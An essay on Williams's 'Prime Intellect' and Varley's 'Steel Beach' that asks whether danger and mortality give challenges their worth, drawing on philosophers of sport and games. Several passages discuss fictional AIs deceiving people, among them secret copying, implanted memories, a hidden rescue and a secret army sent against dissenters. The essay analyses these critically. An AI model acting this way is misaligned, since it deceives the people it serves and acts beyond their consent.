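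Even if Caroline is right that the stimulation amounts to death, it doesn't follow that Prime Intellect should reverse the Change. She says the machine will have to obey people who ask for the stimulation. But the First Law outranks the Second, so it should refuse them, just as it now refuses to let anybody repeat her infection. Refusing would be a much smaller step than undoing the world. The Action Potential doesn't account for this option because it compares only reversing the Change with leaving it alone.

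Lawrence tells Caroline twice that Prime Intellect can't reverse the Change because it doesn't have enough resources left. She answers that it will do something. He thinks everything will most likely lock up forever with everyone inside. Neither of them asks any of the trillions of people who would be trapped, which seems a worse fault than any gap in the argument.

He gives in anyway. He suspects that she is right about the long run, and he is tired of sitting on an island watching numbers. His last request gives Prime Intellect an example, since the man who has guarded it for six centuries now seems to be going the same way as AnneMarie. The request is weak evidence about anyone else, because he makes it only to push the number down.

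At 0.999, Prime Intellect has to reverse the Change but can't. This conflict crashes the highest-ranking copy of the machine, which can't be restarted because only a higher-ranking copy can restart one that crashes. The house and the palm trees vanish, and Caroline's mind disintegrates.

### What mortality is like

Caroline and Lawrence wake up young again among overgrown holes in the ground. There is nobody else, and they don't have even a fish hook. Lawrence recognises the holes as the basements of the company where he built Prime Intellect and the hospital where Caroline was dying.

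Lawrence has noticed a ring of light in the shadow of a tree. Light bends slightly as it passes the sharp edge of a leaf and forms a faint band on the ground. Prime Intellect simulates light by a simpler method that omits such bands unless somebody asks for them. Lawrence concludes that this is the real Earth and that he and Caroline can die. She is delighted, while he weeps for all the people he thinks he has killed.

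Caroline's old sport was good training. She has started so many exhibitions with nothing, in a strange place, that she has a fire going within an hour. She tells Lawrence that she might be a little worried only if she were handcuffed and six or seven men were hunting her with rifles and a helicopter.

Within about a week she has given up the sport. "No more Death stunts," she says in Williams's eighth chapter, and she wants this life to go on as long as possible. In the same conversation she proposes walking to Arkansas, where she was born, more than a thousand miles away. Lawrence objects that they could be killed. She thinks they probably won't be, and that they would be bored if they settled where they are, while the journey "would be something to do".

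The journey differs from the sport because she does everything she can to stay alive, whereas in an exhibition she expects to die. The couple go a long way north to avoid the desert and the Grand Canyon, and they wait for the spring thaw before they try the Rockies. She accepts the danger as part of going somewhere, because the journey matters more to her than complete safety.

She also changes her mind about her friends. Lawrence asks whether she misses Fred, and she says that if she had woken up beside Fred or Palmer, she would have killed him before he could kill her. She says that in the simulated world it was "nothing but a sick game". She had despised Timothy for calling it a game, and now that she can die she agrees with him.

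The couple settle at Hot Springs and raise a family, which grows into a village. By the time Lawrence dies, 42 years after the collapse, the villagers have held four funerals, for a grandson who fell from a cliff, two people killed in hunting accidents, and a woman who died in childbirth. They don't hold funerals for stillborn babies or for babies they leave to die because there is no hope for them. Caroline has taught them that those babies were never human. Her almost six hundred years as queen of the Death Jockeys haven't prepared her for Lawrence's death, and at his pyre she sinks to her knees and wails. Her children are shocked because they have never seen her cry.

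Caroline is responsible for some of the danger. She never shows the family how to make a bow, because she believes somebody would one day shoot his brother with it. Without bows, hunters have to get close to animals that can kill them, and she accepts that some of her descendants will die as a result. She also smashes old engraved signs so that the children won't learn from them. Lawrence never approves of this plan. Caroline chooses how dangerous her descendants' world will be, much as the host of an exhibition does for a Death Jockey, except that the Death Jockey first agrees to the danger by signing a contract.

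When she is dying, 31 years after Lawrence's death, she tells her eldest daughter, Nugget, that the simulated world was the worst thing ever, because neither pain nor accomplishment mattered there. Her tattoos matter to her now because she will die with them. But she would still choose to rise from the hot spring as a girl again and go back to her people if she could, because there are so few of them that one disease could wipe them out. Prime Intellect restored her like that dozens of times, and she hated it, apparently because she had nothing worth coming back for.

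She dies without knowing whether she was right. If this way of living doesn't work either, she wonders, what would that mean?

### The chapter Williams didn't write

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams allows for a quite different reading. If Caroline and Lawrence woke up in the simulated world again, in a ninth chapter he never wrote, then Prime Intellect would have provided their mortal life. It had mistakenly prepared for the wrong needs, and all of chapter eight might show it working out how to keep people happy in the long term. It would have learned that it can't rely entirely on what people think they need.

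Lawrence's ring of light doesn't rule this out. It shows that he isn't in one of Prime Intellect's ordinary worlds, but Prime Intellect would have put the ring there if it wanted to convince him. The rest of the scene is also rather convenient. Out of trillions of people, the two who wake up are the man who built the machine and the woman it watched most closely. They are about a kilometre apart, and one of them is an expert at surviving with nothing.

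On this reading, the couple have a *hidden rescue*, a safety guarantee that the person in danger doesn't know about. Caroline has then been in all four combinations of having or lacking a guarantee and believing or not believing that she has one.

| | Death really is final | The AI will reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks death is final | The nursing home before the Change | The empty Earth, if there is a ninth chapter |
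| She thinks the AI will reverse it | The infection, had the repair failed | Her ordinary exhibitions |

Caroline learned only after her infection that it could have killed her for good. A danger can't affect how people plan or feel unless they know about it or suspect it. If there is a ninth chapter, Caroline was perfectly safe on the empty Earth, yet she lived carefully there for 73 years because she believed she could die. That belief affected her as much as a real risk would have, so making the danger real would have added only the deaths.

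In experiments for the US Army published in 1962, Mitchell Berkun and colleagues showed that the belief that one is in danger can be enough to cause fear. They put soldiers on a plane, told them it was in trouble and would have to crash-land, and gave them forms to fill in. Nothing was wrong with the plane, but most of the men believed the story and were frightened.

Caroline may not have needed even the belief that she could die. When Prime Intellect disappeared, she also gained a man she loved, children, and people who depended on what she knew. She tells Lawrence that she is happy because there are no choices and the road leads in only one direction. She was nearly as determined on his planet, where she knew she couldn't die. Becoming mortal may have helped her mainly because it meant losing a machine that would do everything for her. An AI could have the same effect without lying to anybody,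 by refusing requests more often.

### Hildy Johnson and the Central Computer

John Varley's *Steel Beach* (1992) is about a rescuer that keeps secrets. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Varley, John*, the title compares people to lungfish struggling to breathe on a beach. Aliens have driven humanity off the Earth, and many of the survivors' descendants live on the Moon, where a Central Computer runs everything, including the air supply. Publishers Weekly's *Steel Beach* (1992) describes life there as secure and fairly effortless, with a cure for almost any injury or disease. The narrator, Hildy Johnson, is a tabloid reporter who starts the book as a man and is a woman for most of it. She is depressed and has tried more than once to end her life.

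Hildy reports on slash boxing, a blood sport on the Moon that mixes boxing and knife fighting. Medicine makes the sport possible. According to Shifti's *Steel Beach (Book Review)*, doctors can heal horrible wounds within hours as long as help is nearby and the person doesn't die at once. A slash boxer therefore has most of a Death Jockey's protection and knows it. But a quick enough death is supposed to be final, and at least one boxer in the novel dies.

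The computer has secretly been trying to get around that limit by copying people's memories and re-creating the dead. In other stories in the same series, TV Tropes notes, people openly buy backups as a kind of life insurance. Here the copying is an experiment that the computer considers unethical, as the blogger Keifus points out in *Steel Beach, by John Varley* (2009). Hildy eventually finds out. She is alive after several attempts on her life, but it isn't clear whether the computer rescued her each time or made a new Hildy afterwards. If it can re-create the dead, slash boxers may also be safer than they think.

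The Death Jockeys want danger and expect to come back, whereas Hildy is ill and in despair. Most people who survive a suicide attempt don't go on to die by suicide, so it is easy to justify saving her. It is harder to justify the computer hiding how it saves her and what else it is doing to her.

The computer also tries to treat Hildy with a danger that never happened. She spends a chapter as a castaway, like Robinson Crusoe, then discovers that the computer implanted the memories as an experimental therapy. The treatment resembles chapter eight, with a person alone in a wild place and plenty to do. But Lawrence and Caroline did the work, even if the world around them was a simulation, while Hildy only remembers doing it. She isn't pleased, and the computer later does it again, this time with a children's adventure game. Black Gate's *A Gender Fluid Future on the Moon* (2026) says that Varley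 uses Hildy as a lab rat in an essay on why people shouldn't kill themselves, and the computer uses her in much the same way.

The novel is poor evidence that safety made Hildy ill, though Varley's characters do wonder whether people need risk. The computer is also depressed, and it blames people like her for infecting it. Hildy suggests that the infection may run the other way, as Dauer (2019) recounts in *Steel Beach by John Varley*, and Kirkus Reviews' *Steel Beach* also suggests that the computer's trouble may be causing hers. This is quite plausible, since the computer is linked to everybody's body and brain. A safe life with a healthy computer might have suited her well enough. In a passage that Keifus quotes, Hildy says that she goes on living because she is curious about tomorrow, likes life enough, and is afraid to die. Only the last reason concerns danger, but she also says there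 that she can't imagine killing herself, so her account is not entirely reliable.

In the end the computer goes mad and sends a secret army against a group of dissenters Hildy has joined. She escapes, her newborn child dies, and the computer destroys at least the conscious part of itself. In Keifus's reading, this gives people back a sense of the struggle they are really in, but may also doom them. The Moon was never as safe as it felt, because everyone's air depended on one machine that could break down. This hidden danger, the reverse of a hidden rescue, didn't make people's lives feel any more serious while they were unaware of it.

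### What a hidden rescue costs

Hidden rescue has a lot in its favour because it keeps the fear, the planning and the reason to learn to make fire properly, but nobody dies for good. Caroline told Timothy that real death meant having no idea that a machine was going to put her back. Hidden rescue on the empty Earth would have met even that standard, because she would not have known about it.

Yet Williams is sure that she would be furious on waking up, because she would have spent 73 years believing that she had beaten Prime Intellect. She let descendants die for lack of a bow because she thought the future of humanity depended on it. She also mourned Lawrence for 31 years. If he still counted as human, the First Law required Prime Intellect to restore him, so he was either awake somewhere without her or in storage. The villagers were either people, whom the machine let grieve for children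 it was keeping safe, or a sort of scenery, in which case she had loved people who didn't exist. Mourners who don't know about a rescue suffer as much as if the death had happened.

Williams gives Caroline's daughter, Nugget, a milder version of this experience. For decades Nugget secretly keeps a record on birch bark of the strange words she overhears her parents use. When Caroline is dying, she reveals that she has known for more than fifty years. The secret was harmless and Caroline meant well by saying nothing, but Nugget weeps and says her mother has made a fool of her for her entire life.

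The arrangement can also give itself away. Once somebody suspects a rescuer, they have less reason to be afraid, and every lucky escape gives them more reason to suspect one. Let *s* be the chance that a woman puts on there being a hidden rescuer. If she starts at one in a thousand, and then survives *n* dangers that each kill one person in ten, the odds that somebody is protecting her become

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = (0.001 ÷ 0.999) × (1 ÷ 0.9)ⁿ

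After 40 such dangers *s* is about 6 per cent, after 66 it is about 50 per cent, and after 100 it is about 97 per cent. So the first people to find out would be the daredevils, for whom an AI would most want to arrange this. A cautious person might never face enough danger to notice.

The empty Earth avoids this problem because nobody comes back to it. Caroline's grandson falls off a cliff and, as far as anyone there can tell, stays dead. If Prime Intellect restores him, it does so somewhere else, so the survivors have no reason to be suspicious. But each person learns the secret when they die and wake up, and Prime Intellect can't then give them a second mortal life on the same terms. Williams suggests controlled forgetting. He thinks immortals would have to lose some of what they have gained from time to time anyway, or run out of room to grow, and that they would find this unpleasant.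 Lawrence's rule against altering people would require Prime Intellect to get Caroline's permission before making her forget, and she would not want to give it after being deceived.

Prime Intellect would do better to ask for consent beforehand. An adult who was bored with safety could agree to spend one lifetime believing that death was final, and to forget having agreed. Their consent would remove most of the dishonesty, as it does when patients join a drug trial knowing they may get a placebo. But while someone under even an open-ended Death Contract can beg for release, someone who has forgotten the agreement doesn't know there is anything to be released from. Prime Intellect would have to decide when they had had enough, without reading their mind.

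A person might reasonably accept that for a single lifetime, much as a Death Jockey accepts it for twelve hours, but they couldn't accept it for their children. Nugget never had another life to get bored with, and nobody could have asked her before she was born. If she had fallen from the cliff instead of her nephew, she would have woken among strangers and learned that the world she grew up in was meant to solve a problem she had never had.

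## Whether a challenge is worth less when failure can be undone

Caroline despises Timothy for treating death as a game, and Feli Vitrouv goes wing-flying without a backup. Both seem to think that a challenge is worth more when failing it could end a person's life. Philosophers disagree about this, and mostly discuss mountaineers or Greek gods. Mountaineering is a poor test because the hardest routes are often also the deadliest. A wish-granting AI could make death on a climb reversible without making the climb any easier.

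It helps to consider skill separately from whether failure can be undone. We can roughly measure how much skill matters by subtracting a beginner's chance of success from an expert's. In a coin toss that kills the loser, both have a chance of one half, so the difference is zero. It is also zero in Timothy's cave, where everybody dies. On Lawrence's planet, a visitor who can't swim has no chance, while somebody like Caroline has a fair one.

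| | Death is final | The AI reverses death |
|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot | Caroline and Lawrence's walk to Arkansas; lava-rafting without a backup | Lawrence's Task |
| Skill matters little | A lethal coin toss | A staged death on the circuit |

(Lava-rafting belongs in the top row only for people who steer. A passenger is closer to the coin toss.)

A Death Jockey could object to her place in this table. She is sure to die, but she can die well or badly, just as a high diver always reaches the water but is marked on how she gets there. The table shows only whether skill helps players survive.

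### Difficulty without danger

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought difficulty alone was enough for people to live well. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole more quickly by dropping it in by hand, but the rules forbid that, and she accepts the rules because there would be no golf without them.

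Suits took his hero from Aesop's fable, in which the grasshopper plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits's Grasshopper spends his last days defending play, and asks what people would do in a utopia where they could have anything by thinking of it. According to Research Outreach, they get bored and turn to games. John Striver builds houses although he could have them without building them. William Seeker works on scientific problems that computers have already solved. Both have turned down an easier way, so both are playing games by Suits's definition.

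The Death Jockeys have done much the same with dying. Suits came close to inventing them in *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel published after his death. He considers a rule there that requires a player whose goal is self-destruction to create obstacles to it that only skill can overcome.

Bernard Suits's definition of a game leaves open whether players can really get hurt. In the sixth chapter of *The Grasshopper*, two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, keep cheating each other, so they decide to play a game with no rules, a fight to the death. But they have to agree when to start, and that is a rule. A fight that kills somebody for good can therefore be a game, so Timothy could call his sport a game without meaning that it was trivial.

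By the same definition, Caroline wasn't playing on Lawrence's planet. The five Death Jockeys accepted his obstacles for the sake of the puzzle, but she would have wished herself onto his beach if he had let her. The Marginalian (2026) lists the people who, according to Suits, ruin games for others: triflers keep the rules but ignore the goal, cheats pursue the goal but ignore the rules, and spoilsports care about neither. When Caroline used a trap to get out of Timothy's cave early, she was probably a trifler.

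The ants in Suits's book reply that work matters and games don't, so a life of nothing but games isn't worth living. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that nobody today can tell whether such a life is worth living. If the games of utopia are like ours, people will eventually tire of them, and if they are very different, we can't judge whether they are worth playing. Defenders of Suits answer that people already play open games, such as make-believe, which have no set end. The philosopher Steffen Borge doubts that utopian games would hold anybody's attention. These arguments are about whether games could fill an endless life, so they don't count against a single hard game whose players come back to life.

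Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) explains why an unnecessary obstacle might be worth overcoming. She defines an achievement as a process that takes intense effort and competently brings about some result. She thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the will and the ability to reason, which she counts among the central human capacities. Struggling up a pointless hill is therefore an achievement, unlike winning a lottery. On this account, Prime Intellect's guarantee that Caroline would not die would not make her 186 days at sea any less of an achievement.

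Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, reached a similar view in Fun Theory, a series of posts about what would make a very good future worth living in. In *High Challenge* (2008), he argues that machines should take over low-quality work and leave people better work rather than none. People can care about how they reach a result as well as the result itself, and a good game has to be fun to play, not just to win. One reader commented that, although he was fairly wealthy, quite fit and free to do almost anything else, he had spent just over 1,000 hours in three years on *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which characters come back when they die.

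Yudkowsky doesn't think that every lasting danger improves life. In another post, "Devil's Offers", he worries about a world that constantly tempts people with things that could ruin them for good if they gave in even once. Prime Intellect offers everyone such a temptation, the stimulation that AnneMarie chose. It is probably the most serious danger left after the Change, and people can resist it by strength of will. Hardly anyone would say that Caroline's life is better because she might give in one day.

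Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world in which machines do everything better than people. People there can still have what he calls artificial purpose, a goal they adopt, or someone else gives them, so that they have something to aim at. Some of these goals must be reached in a particular way. A golfer who wants to go round in under eighty strokes can't have a machine play for her, because then she wouldn't have done it.

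A goal like this is weak because its owner can usually drop it. Fred's injuries heal slowly only as long as he wants them to. A goal that comes from someone else is harder to drop. Caroline couldn't change Lawrence's terms or have a machine row for her.

If difficulty is all that counts, the Task should be worth as much as an equally hard journey among real dangers, but most people don't judge that way. Suppose a climber does the same route twice with the same moves, first with a rope and then without. Most people would be more impressed by the second climb, even if they wished she hadn't done it. Bradford could answer that the second climb was harder because she also had to control her fear.

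This answer is partly right, but under it, credit depends only on fear and not on actual danger. A climber who never feels afraid would get no extra credit for leaving the rope behind, while one who wrongly believed her rope had come undone would get full credit. Caroline's achievement on the empty Earth would also be the same whether or not Prime Intellect was secretly standing by.

### Roger Williams and the bored card counters

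Roger Williams bases his view of hard tasks on the idea that "fun and happiness are states, but life is a process". In his view, power can't make people happy because it gives them the result of a task without the change that comes from doing it. He thinks humans need that change because the need drives them to survive and continue the species. An AI could rewire everybody to be content without changing, but he doubts they would still be human, or even alive.

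He explains his main characters' unhappiness in the same way. None of them can grow further in a direction that interests them: Lawrence can't repair Prime Intellect, Caroline has had to take a direction she never wanted, and Fred can't kill anybody. Fred is an awkward example because he shows that growth isn't always worth having, and a world that keeps a murderer from killing may be working properly.

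His best evidence is the bored card counters. Winning the first million at blackjack was an adventure, he writes, and winning the second was "just a grind". But these players had both mastered the game and made its losses reversible, because they could expect to win back later anything they lost one evening.

Some typical figures show how this works. Let a counter's advantage be 1 per cent of the average bet, and let a typical hand swing by 1.15 bets either way. The chance of being ahead after *n* hands is then roughly

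Φ(0.01√*n* ÷ 1.15)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. After an hour, or about 80 hands, the chance is 53 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. After 1,000 hours it is over 99 per cent. (This assumes that the player doesn't run out of money first.) So a bad night at the tables was rather like a death on the circuit, unpleasant but certain to come right.

The card counters' example therefore doesn't show whether mastery or safety made them bored. A beginner with unlimited money would still have the whole game to learn, and might well enjoy it, as people enjoy chess without betting on it. An expert who staked his house on the game would stop being bored, but he would probably be anxious rather than happy. Mastery seems the better explanation, and it is the one Williams gives.

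It also fits the quarrel in the cave. Timothy, who is 22 and still improving, is happy with his sport. Caroline has been through most kinds of violent death and finds his course dull. She blames the lack of real danger, but she might just be too experienced for the course.

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams made boredom the main objection to living for ever. He discussed an opera about a woman who has been 42 for three centuries and no longer cares about anything. He argued that someone whose character stays the same will eventually have done everything that could interest them, while someone who changes enough to avoid this is no longer the person who wanted to live for ever. Critics reply that children change just as much when they grow up, yet still have reason to look forward to it. Even if Williams is right, the problem he describes comes from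 the length of a life, so a Death Jockey in her first ten years on the circuit wouldn't face it yet.

### Danger as part of what is valuable

J. S. Russell, a philosopher of sport, gave danger a much larger part in "The Value of Dangerous Sport" (2005). He thinks safe activities can seem anaemic next to a sport that tests a person's body, will, emotions and ingenuity together "under conditions of physical duress and danger at the limits of our being". People who get through such a test learn that they can exceed what they thought were their limits, and in doing so they affirm who they are. Sailors (2025), in *Virtuous connections along Russell's route*, includes self-affirmation among the themes drawn from five of his articles.

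A staged death would do badly by this standard. Palmer's exhibition put Caroline under more than enough duress but required almost no judgement from her. The Task tests nearly everything on Russell's list, but it carries no chance of lasting injury or final death, so Russell would presumably rank it below the walk to Arkansas.

Howe (2008) argues in *Remote Sport* that risk in wild places is valuable for self-knowledge rather than self-affirmation, and that it can enhance some experiences but isn't necessary. Caroline's history partly supports Howe. She learned from the Task that she could build a boat and cross an ocean alone, though she was at no risk of permanent death. But in almost six hundred years of dying, she never found out how she would behave if her life were really at stake. She found out within about a week of the collapse, when she gave up stunts and began to take care, and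 for that she needed only to believe that she could die.

Ebert and Robertson, two philosophers who are also climbers, give the fullest defence of danger in *A Plea for Risk* (2013). They argue that mountaineering can be worth doing partly because it is risky. The risk counts in its favour only if the climber has good reason to believe, from what she knows of the route and her own ability, that the risk is acceptable, and then gets up the mountain by skill rather than luck.

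When a climber meets these conditions, Ebert and Robertson think she gains at least two things. One is an intense awareness of herself and her surroundings. They quote the extreme skier Stefano de Benedetti: "When you are in a situation where if you fall you die, everything changes." The other is the experience of being effective, of setting out to do something hard and staying in control while doing it. They think the danger is part of these experiences, not just a way of producing them, and that it has to be real because the value lies in the experience of actually taking a risk and overcoming it.

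So Williams's unwritten ninth chapter would matter to Ebert and Robertson, though not to Bradford. If Prime Intellect was ready to restore Caroline all along, she didn't overcome the risk she thought she had overcome. Without that chapter, her walk to Arkansas is almost a model of what Ebert and Robertson admire, because she is an expert who knows the dangers and takes a long detour to avoid the worst of them.

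Their view is more favorable to the Task than it first appears. They treat risk as a combination of how likely a loss is and how serious it would be, and the loss need not be death. Caroline could have lost most of a year's work and her chance of confronting Lawrence. That would have been less serious than dying, but she faced the risk with great skill.

### Danger as a price

A simpler explanation is that people who climb dangerous mountains want other things and put up with the danger. Ebert and Robertson discuss a version of this by the philosopher Kevin Krein, who thinks climbers value nature, a personal challenge, freedom from the rules of ordinary life, and feelings such as exhilaration and fulfilment. He argues that danger can't be what attracts them, because there are much easier ways to get a thrill from it, such as driving fast or playing Russian roulette.

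Ebert and Robertson answer that a climber's exhilaration is of a special kind. Their example is Louis Lachenal, one of the first two people to climb Annapurna, in 1950. Frostbite on that expedition ended his serious climbing. His friend Lionel Terray recorded that Lachenal tried to replace climbing with dangerous driving, and that it didn't work.

Lachenal's story shows that danger alone wasn't enough for him, but not that he needed danger, because he had also lost the mountains and the use of his skill. The rest of Ebert and Robertson's answer has the same problem. They say the special exhilaration comes from hard or unprotected climbs, isolation on a big face, and long physical hardship. An AI that restored the dead could leave nearly all of this in place. They might say the result wouldn't really be mountaineering, but that wouldn't prove it was worth less.

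They quote another skier, Eric Pehota, who says that coming close to death makes a person feel more alive. But he explains this by describing two or three weeks of soup and icy cold, after which any burger is the best of one's life. Hardship alone would explain that pleasure. Caroline was not guaranteed comfort on Lawrence's ocean, so she could have felt the same pleasure at her first proper meal.

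Krein's side has trouble explaining why people admire mountaineers. Philosophy Now's *What's the Value of Mountaineering* points out that people don't usually hold up pure pleasure-seekers as examples to follow, so pleasure can't explain the admiration. This counts against anyone who thinks that climbers accept danger only for enjoyment. It counts less against Krein, who also lists challenge, because people may admire climbers for their skill and endurance.

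Climbers have a similar dispute about drilling metal bolts into the rock to hold a falling climber's rope. In *Adventure, climbing excellence and the practice of ‘bolting’*, Ebert and Robertson discuss the traditional belief that wilderness routes should stay free of bolts. A bolt is a little like a backup, since it makes a fall matter less without making the rock less steep. But it also spares the climber from finding places for her own equipment, which takes skill and nerve, so someone who objects to bolts may be defending difficulty rather than danger. A backup would be a better test of whether danger matters, because it doesn't make the climb easier.

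In *A Plea for Risk*, Ebert and Robertson go too far when they say they find it hard to see how something that gives mountaineering its value could also make it unjustified. The same feature often does both in other activities. Speed is part of what makes motor racing worth watching, but a race can still be too fast to allow. Danger might likewise add value to a climb, but not enough to justify the risk.

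If a Disposable with 300 years ahead of her takes a one-in-a-million risk of death on each flight, she loses an average of about two and a half hours of life per flight. The permanence of death has to improve the flight only enough to make up for that, which is easy to believe. At one in 10,000, she loses about eleven days, and a single afternoon would have to be extraordinarily good to make up for it. So someone who agrees with Ebert and Robertson that danger has value could still tell most people to keep their backups.

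### Whether someone who can't die can be brave

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum once thought that some virtues need death, and her clearest example was the Greek gods. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) she describes courage as "a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of death", so the gods, who never face death, can have at most a "pale simulacrum" of it when they are in pain. She had made a similar point about sport in her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990), arguing that athletes achieve something by straining against the limits of a human body, which a god who can be anywhere at will doesn't have.

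In the same chapter of *The Therapy of Desire*, Nussbaum argues that immortals' relationships would become optional and playful, as they are among Homer's gods, because parents wouldn't have to keep their children alive. Caroline's friendships after the Change are rather like this. She and Palmer joke about her death minutes after he kills her, but once she is mortal she says she would have killed him on sight.

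Nussbaum was less strict both before and afterwards. In an earlier book, she wrote in a discussion of Aristotle that there is no courage without the risk of death "or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). That wording would allow many immortals to be courageous, since they could still suffer serious damage. In "The Damage of Death" (2013) she accepted that an immortal could struggle against pain, weakness, poverty, injustice and athletic injury, and that these are "limit enough to give the virtues their point".

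Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, had already challenged Nussbaum on this. He says people can be brave about terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love, and an immortal could suffer from a failed marriage for longer than anyone does now. He also imagines immortal philosophers trying to publish in a leading journal. Getting a paper accepted would be as hard as before, and it would be humiliating to have lived that long and published only once.

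Andrew Stark argues in *The Consolations of Mortality* (2016) that a brave person who risks death for something must care about it more than about staying alive. An immortal could still lose that thing, and risking it might take even more courage than risking death.

However, Prime Intellect removes disfigurement, illness and poverty as well as death. *And All Shall Be Changed*, Bierson's paper about virtue in the Christian afterlife, illustrates the problem with a gift of ten dollars, which is generous from somebody who has only ten dollars but trivial from a millionaire. A person with infinite money could never be generous with it, because no gift would leave them with less. Similarly, a Death Jockey can't sacrifice her life for a friend, because she will have it back in a moment.

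Caroline can still give up her comfort for others, and she can be brave about pain, since Prime Intellect won't remove it once a contract has begun. Whether her exhibitions count as courage depends on what the pain is for. Aristotle thought that a brave person faces danger for the sake of something fine, and a higher rating is a weak reason. Her voyage is a better example of courage, because she endured burns, hunger and half a year alone to confront Lawrence about the stored worlds.

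Bierson also considers whether gods might be brave in another sense, because they would risk their lives if they were mortal. He grants that they might, but doubts that they would have any reason to care, just as he wouldn't mind hearing that he lacked the physique to hunt with a spear. This seems right about gods, who will never be mortal, but people who depend on a machine for their immortality could lose it. When Prime Intellect crashes, Caroline needs qualities that most people in the simulated world had stopped practising.

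### How the views compare

The table sets out what each view implies about four of the cases.

| What gives a challenge its worth | Walk to Arkansas | Lawrence's Task | Lethal coin toss | Staged death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Suits, Bradford) | High | Just as high, if equally hard | None | None, unless dying well is a skill |
| Growth (Roger Williams) | High | High until the player masters it | None | Some for a beginner, little for a veteran |
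| Danger faced with skill (Russell, Ebert and Robertson) | Highest | Lower, because there is less to lose | None | Very little |
| Courage in the face of death (Nussbaum in 1994) | Real courage | An imitation of courage | Rashness | An imitation of courage |
| Other goods, with danger as a price (Krein) | High, minus the danger | Highest, if it offers the same goods | A pure loss | Pain for little return |

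If finality were valuable by itself, staking one's life on a coin toss would have some value, yet nobody praises it. The defenders of danger therefore need finality to multiply the worth of something else. Let *S* be the worth of exercising skill and *b* the extra share that real danger adds, so that the whole is *S*(1 + *b*). A coin toss takes no skill, so *S* is zero and the whole is zero however large *b* is.

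Common judgement is divided about the top row. Many people would admire someone more for crossing an ocean with no hope of rescue than for crossing it with a radio. But they would think badly of an expedition leader who left the radio at home to make the crossing count for more. These reactions are compatible because the first is about how much courage a person showed and the second is about what anybody should do. Krein can explain why a sailor should take the radio, and Ebert and Robertson can explain why she seems more impressive without it.

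Lava-rafting without a backup is harder to classify than the walk to Arkansas, although both require skill and risk permanent death. Caroline and Lawrence have no guarantee of survival to give up, but the rafter has chosen to give up hers. Suits's account of games doesn't easily support her choice, because the rules of a game forbid easier ways of reaching the goal, and a backup doesn't get anyone down the river, so refusing one adds no obstacle. Bradford could credit her with mastering more fear. Otherwise, she has to argue that danger itself improves an already difficult activity, which Ebert and Robertson believe and Krein denies. I think she may be right, but only up to a point, because every reason she can give for refusing a backup is also a reason to steer well, and steering well makes the refusal matter less.

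The Task suggests that Caroline may have chosen the wrong thing to make irreversible. She could permanently lose her chance to meet Lawrence, so she had good reason to take the voyage seriously even without risking her life.

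## Evidence from dangerous sport and from permanent death in video games

Williams decided that Caroline would take her voyage more seriously than her deaths, and that Timothy would be happy with a sport that did him no lasting harm. A good novelist can make nearly any choice believable, including these. Skydivers, mountain climbers and people who play video games in which characters die for good provide a partial check on his choices.

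### What a story can be evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He writes that more than half the time he tries to talk about advanced AI, people start with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't think these stories are true. But a story has one definite outcome, with no indication of how likely it is, and its writers chose that outcome because it made a good story. Somebody who starts from the story and adjusts a little for realism will probably end up much too close to it.

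Invented outcomes prove little about immortality, because writers can invent opposite ones. In Williams's story, Caroline feels after six centuries that her life means nothing, while in Iceman's, most of the people in Equestria show no sign of boredom after hundreds of millions of years.

In "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014), the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends learning from fiction by comparing novels with laboratory experiments, which are also artificial. Just as a chemist purifies a sample so that one property stands out, a novelist can arrange events so that readers notice something they would have missed among the details of ordinary life. They can then look for it outside the book.

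Yudkowsky and Elgin can both be right, because some events in a story follow from its set-up and others are the author's choice. For example, once Prime Intellect can move matter anywhere, the First Law makes it interfere with everybody. Readers can work this out from the wording of the law without having to trust Williams. A story can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who thinks a machine bound to protect people could never permit a lethal sport has to explain what is wrong with the Death Contract. But nothing in the set-up requires Caroline to despise Timothy, or to give up stunts within about a week of becoming mortal. Those are guesses about psychology, and the best way to test them is to look at how real people behave.

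### Skydivers and mountaineers

The sociologist Stephen Lyng got to know a group of skydivers by flying their jump plane. He watched and interviewed them, and in 1990 he published a theory of what he called *edgework*. He describes this voluntary risk-taking as "negotiating the boundary between chaos and order" (quoted in Laurendeau and Brunschot). An edgeworker goes as close as she can to losing control and relies on her skill to stop in time.

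Lyng's skydivers had little interest in gambling or in dangers they couldn't control. They tended to think skill decided who survived, even where luck plainly played a part, and when a jumper died, they often looked for something the jumper had done wrong.

Lawrence's Task would count as edgework, but most of Caroline's exhibitions wouldn't, because she dies whatever she does. If the Death Jockeys resembled Lyng's skydivers, they would probably find a staged death rather pointless and be eager to attempt the Task.

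Skydivers also hold one another back, and Laurendeau and Brunschot found that this was the most pervasive control over them. On the circuit, nobody has much reason to restrain a reckless newcomer, and Caroline tells her less experienced challengers to go away and die more often.

Lyng thought that modern work drove people to edgework by giving them too little room for skill and spontaneity. If so, edgework should be very common in the world after the Change, where nobody needs anybody's work. Robert Fletcher's *Living on the Edge* gives this some support. He notes that risk sports flourish mainly in rich societies designed to spare people hardship, and that many participants blame society for driving them to it. But the participants come largely from the professional middle class, who have more freedom at work than most people, so money and free time may explain as much as boredom does. Mellor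 and Shilling argue that edgework began as an escape from bureaucratic life and has since also become an approved way of dealing with uncertainty. If its meaning can change that much in a few decades, it is hard to be confident about what people would want from danger after six centuries.

Psychologists have usually explained dangerous sport by *sensation seeking*, an appetite for new and intense experiences. Barlow (2012), in *The motives for participation in high-risk sport*, points out that the standard questionnaire for this trait is flawed because it asks people whether they would like to try parachute jumping or be mountain climbers. Parachutists and climbers therefore get high scores for wanting to do what they already do.

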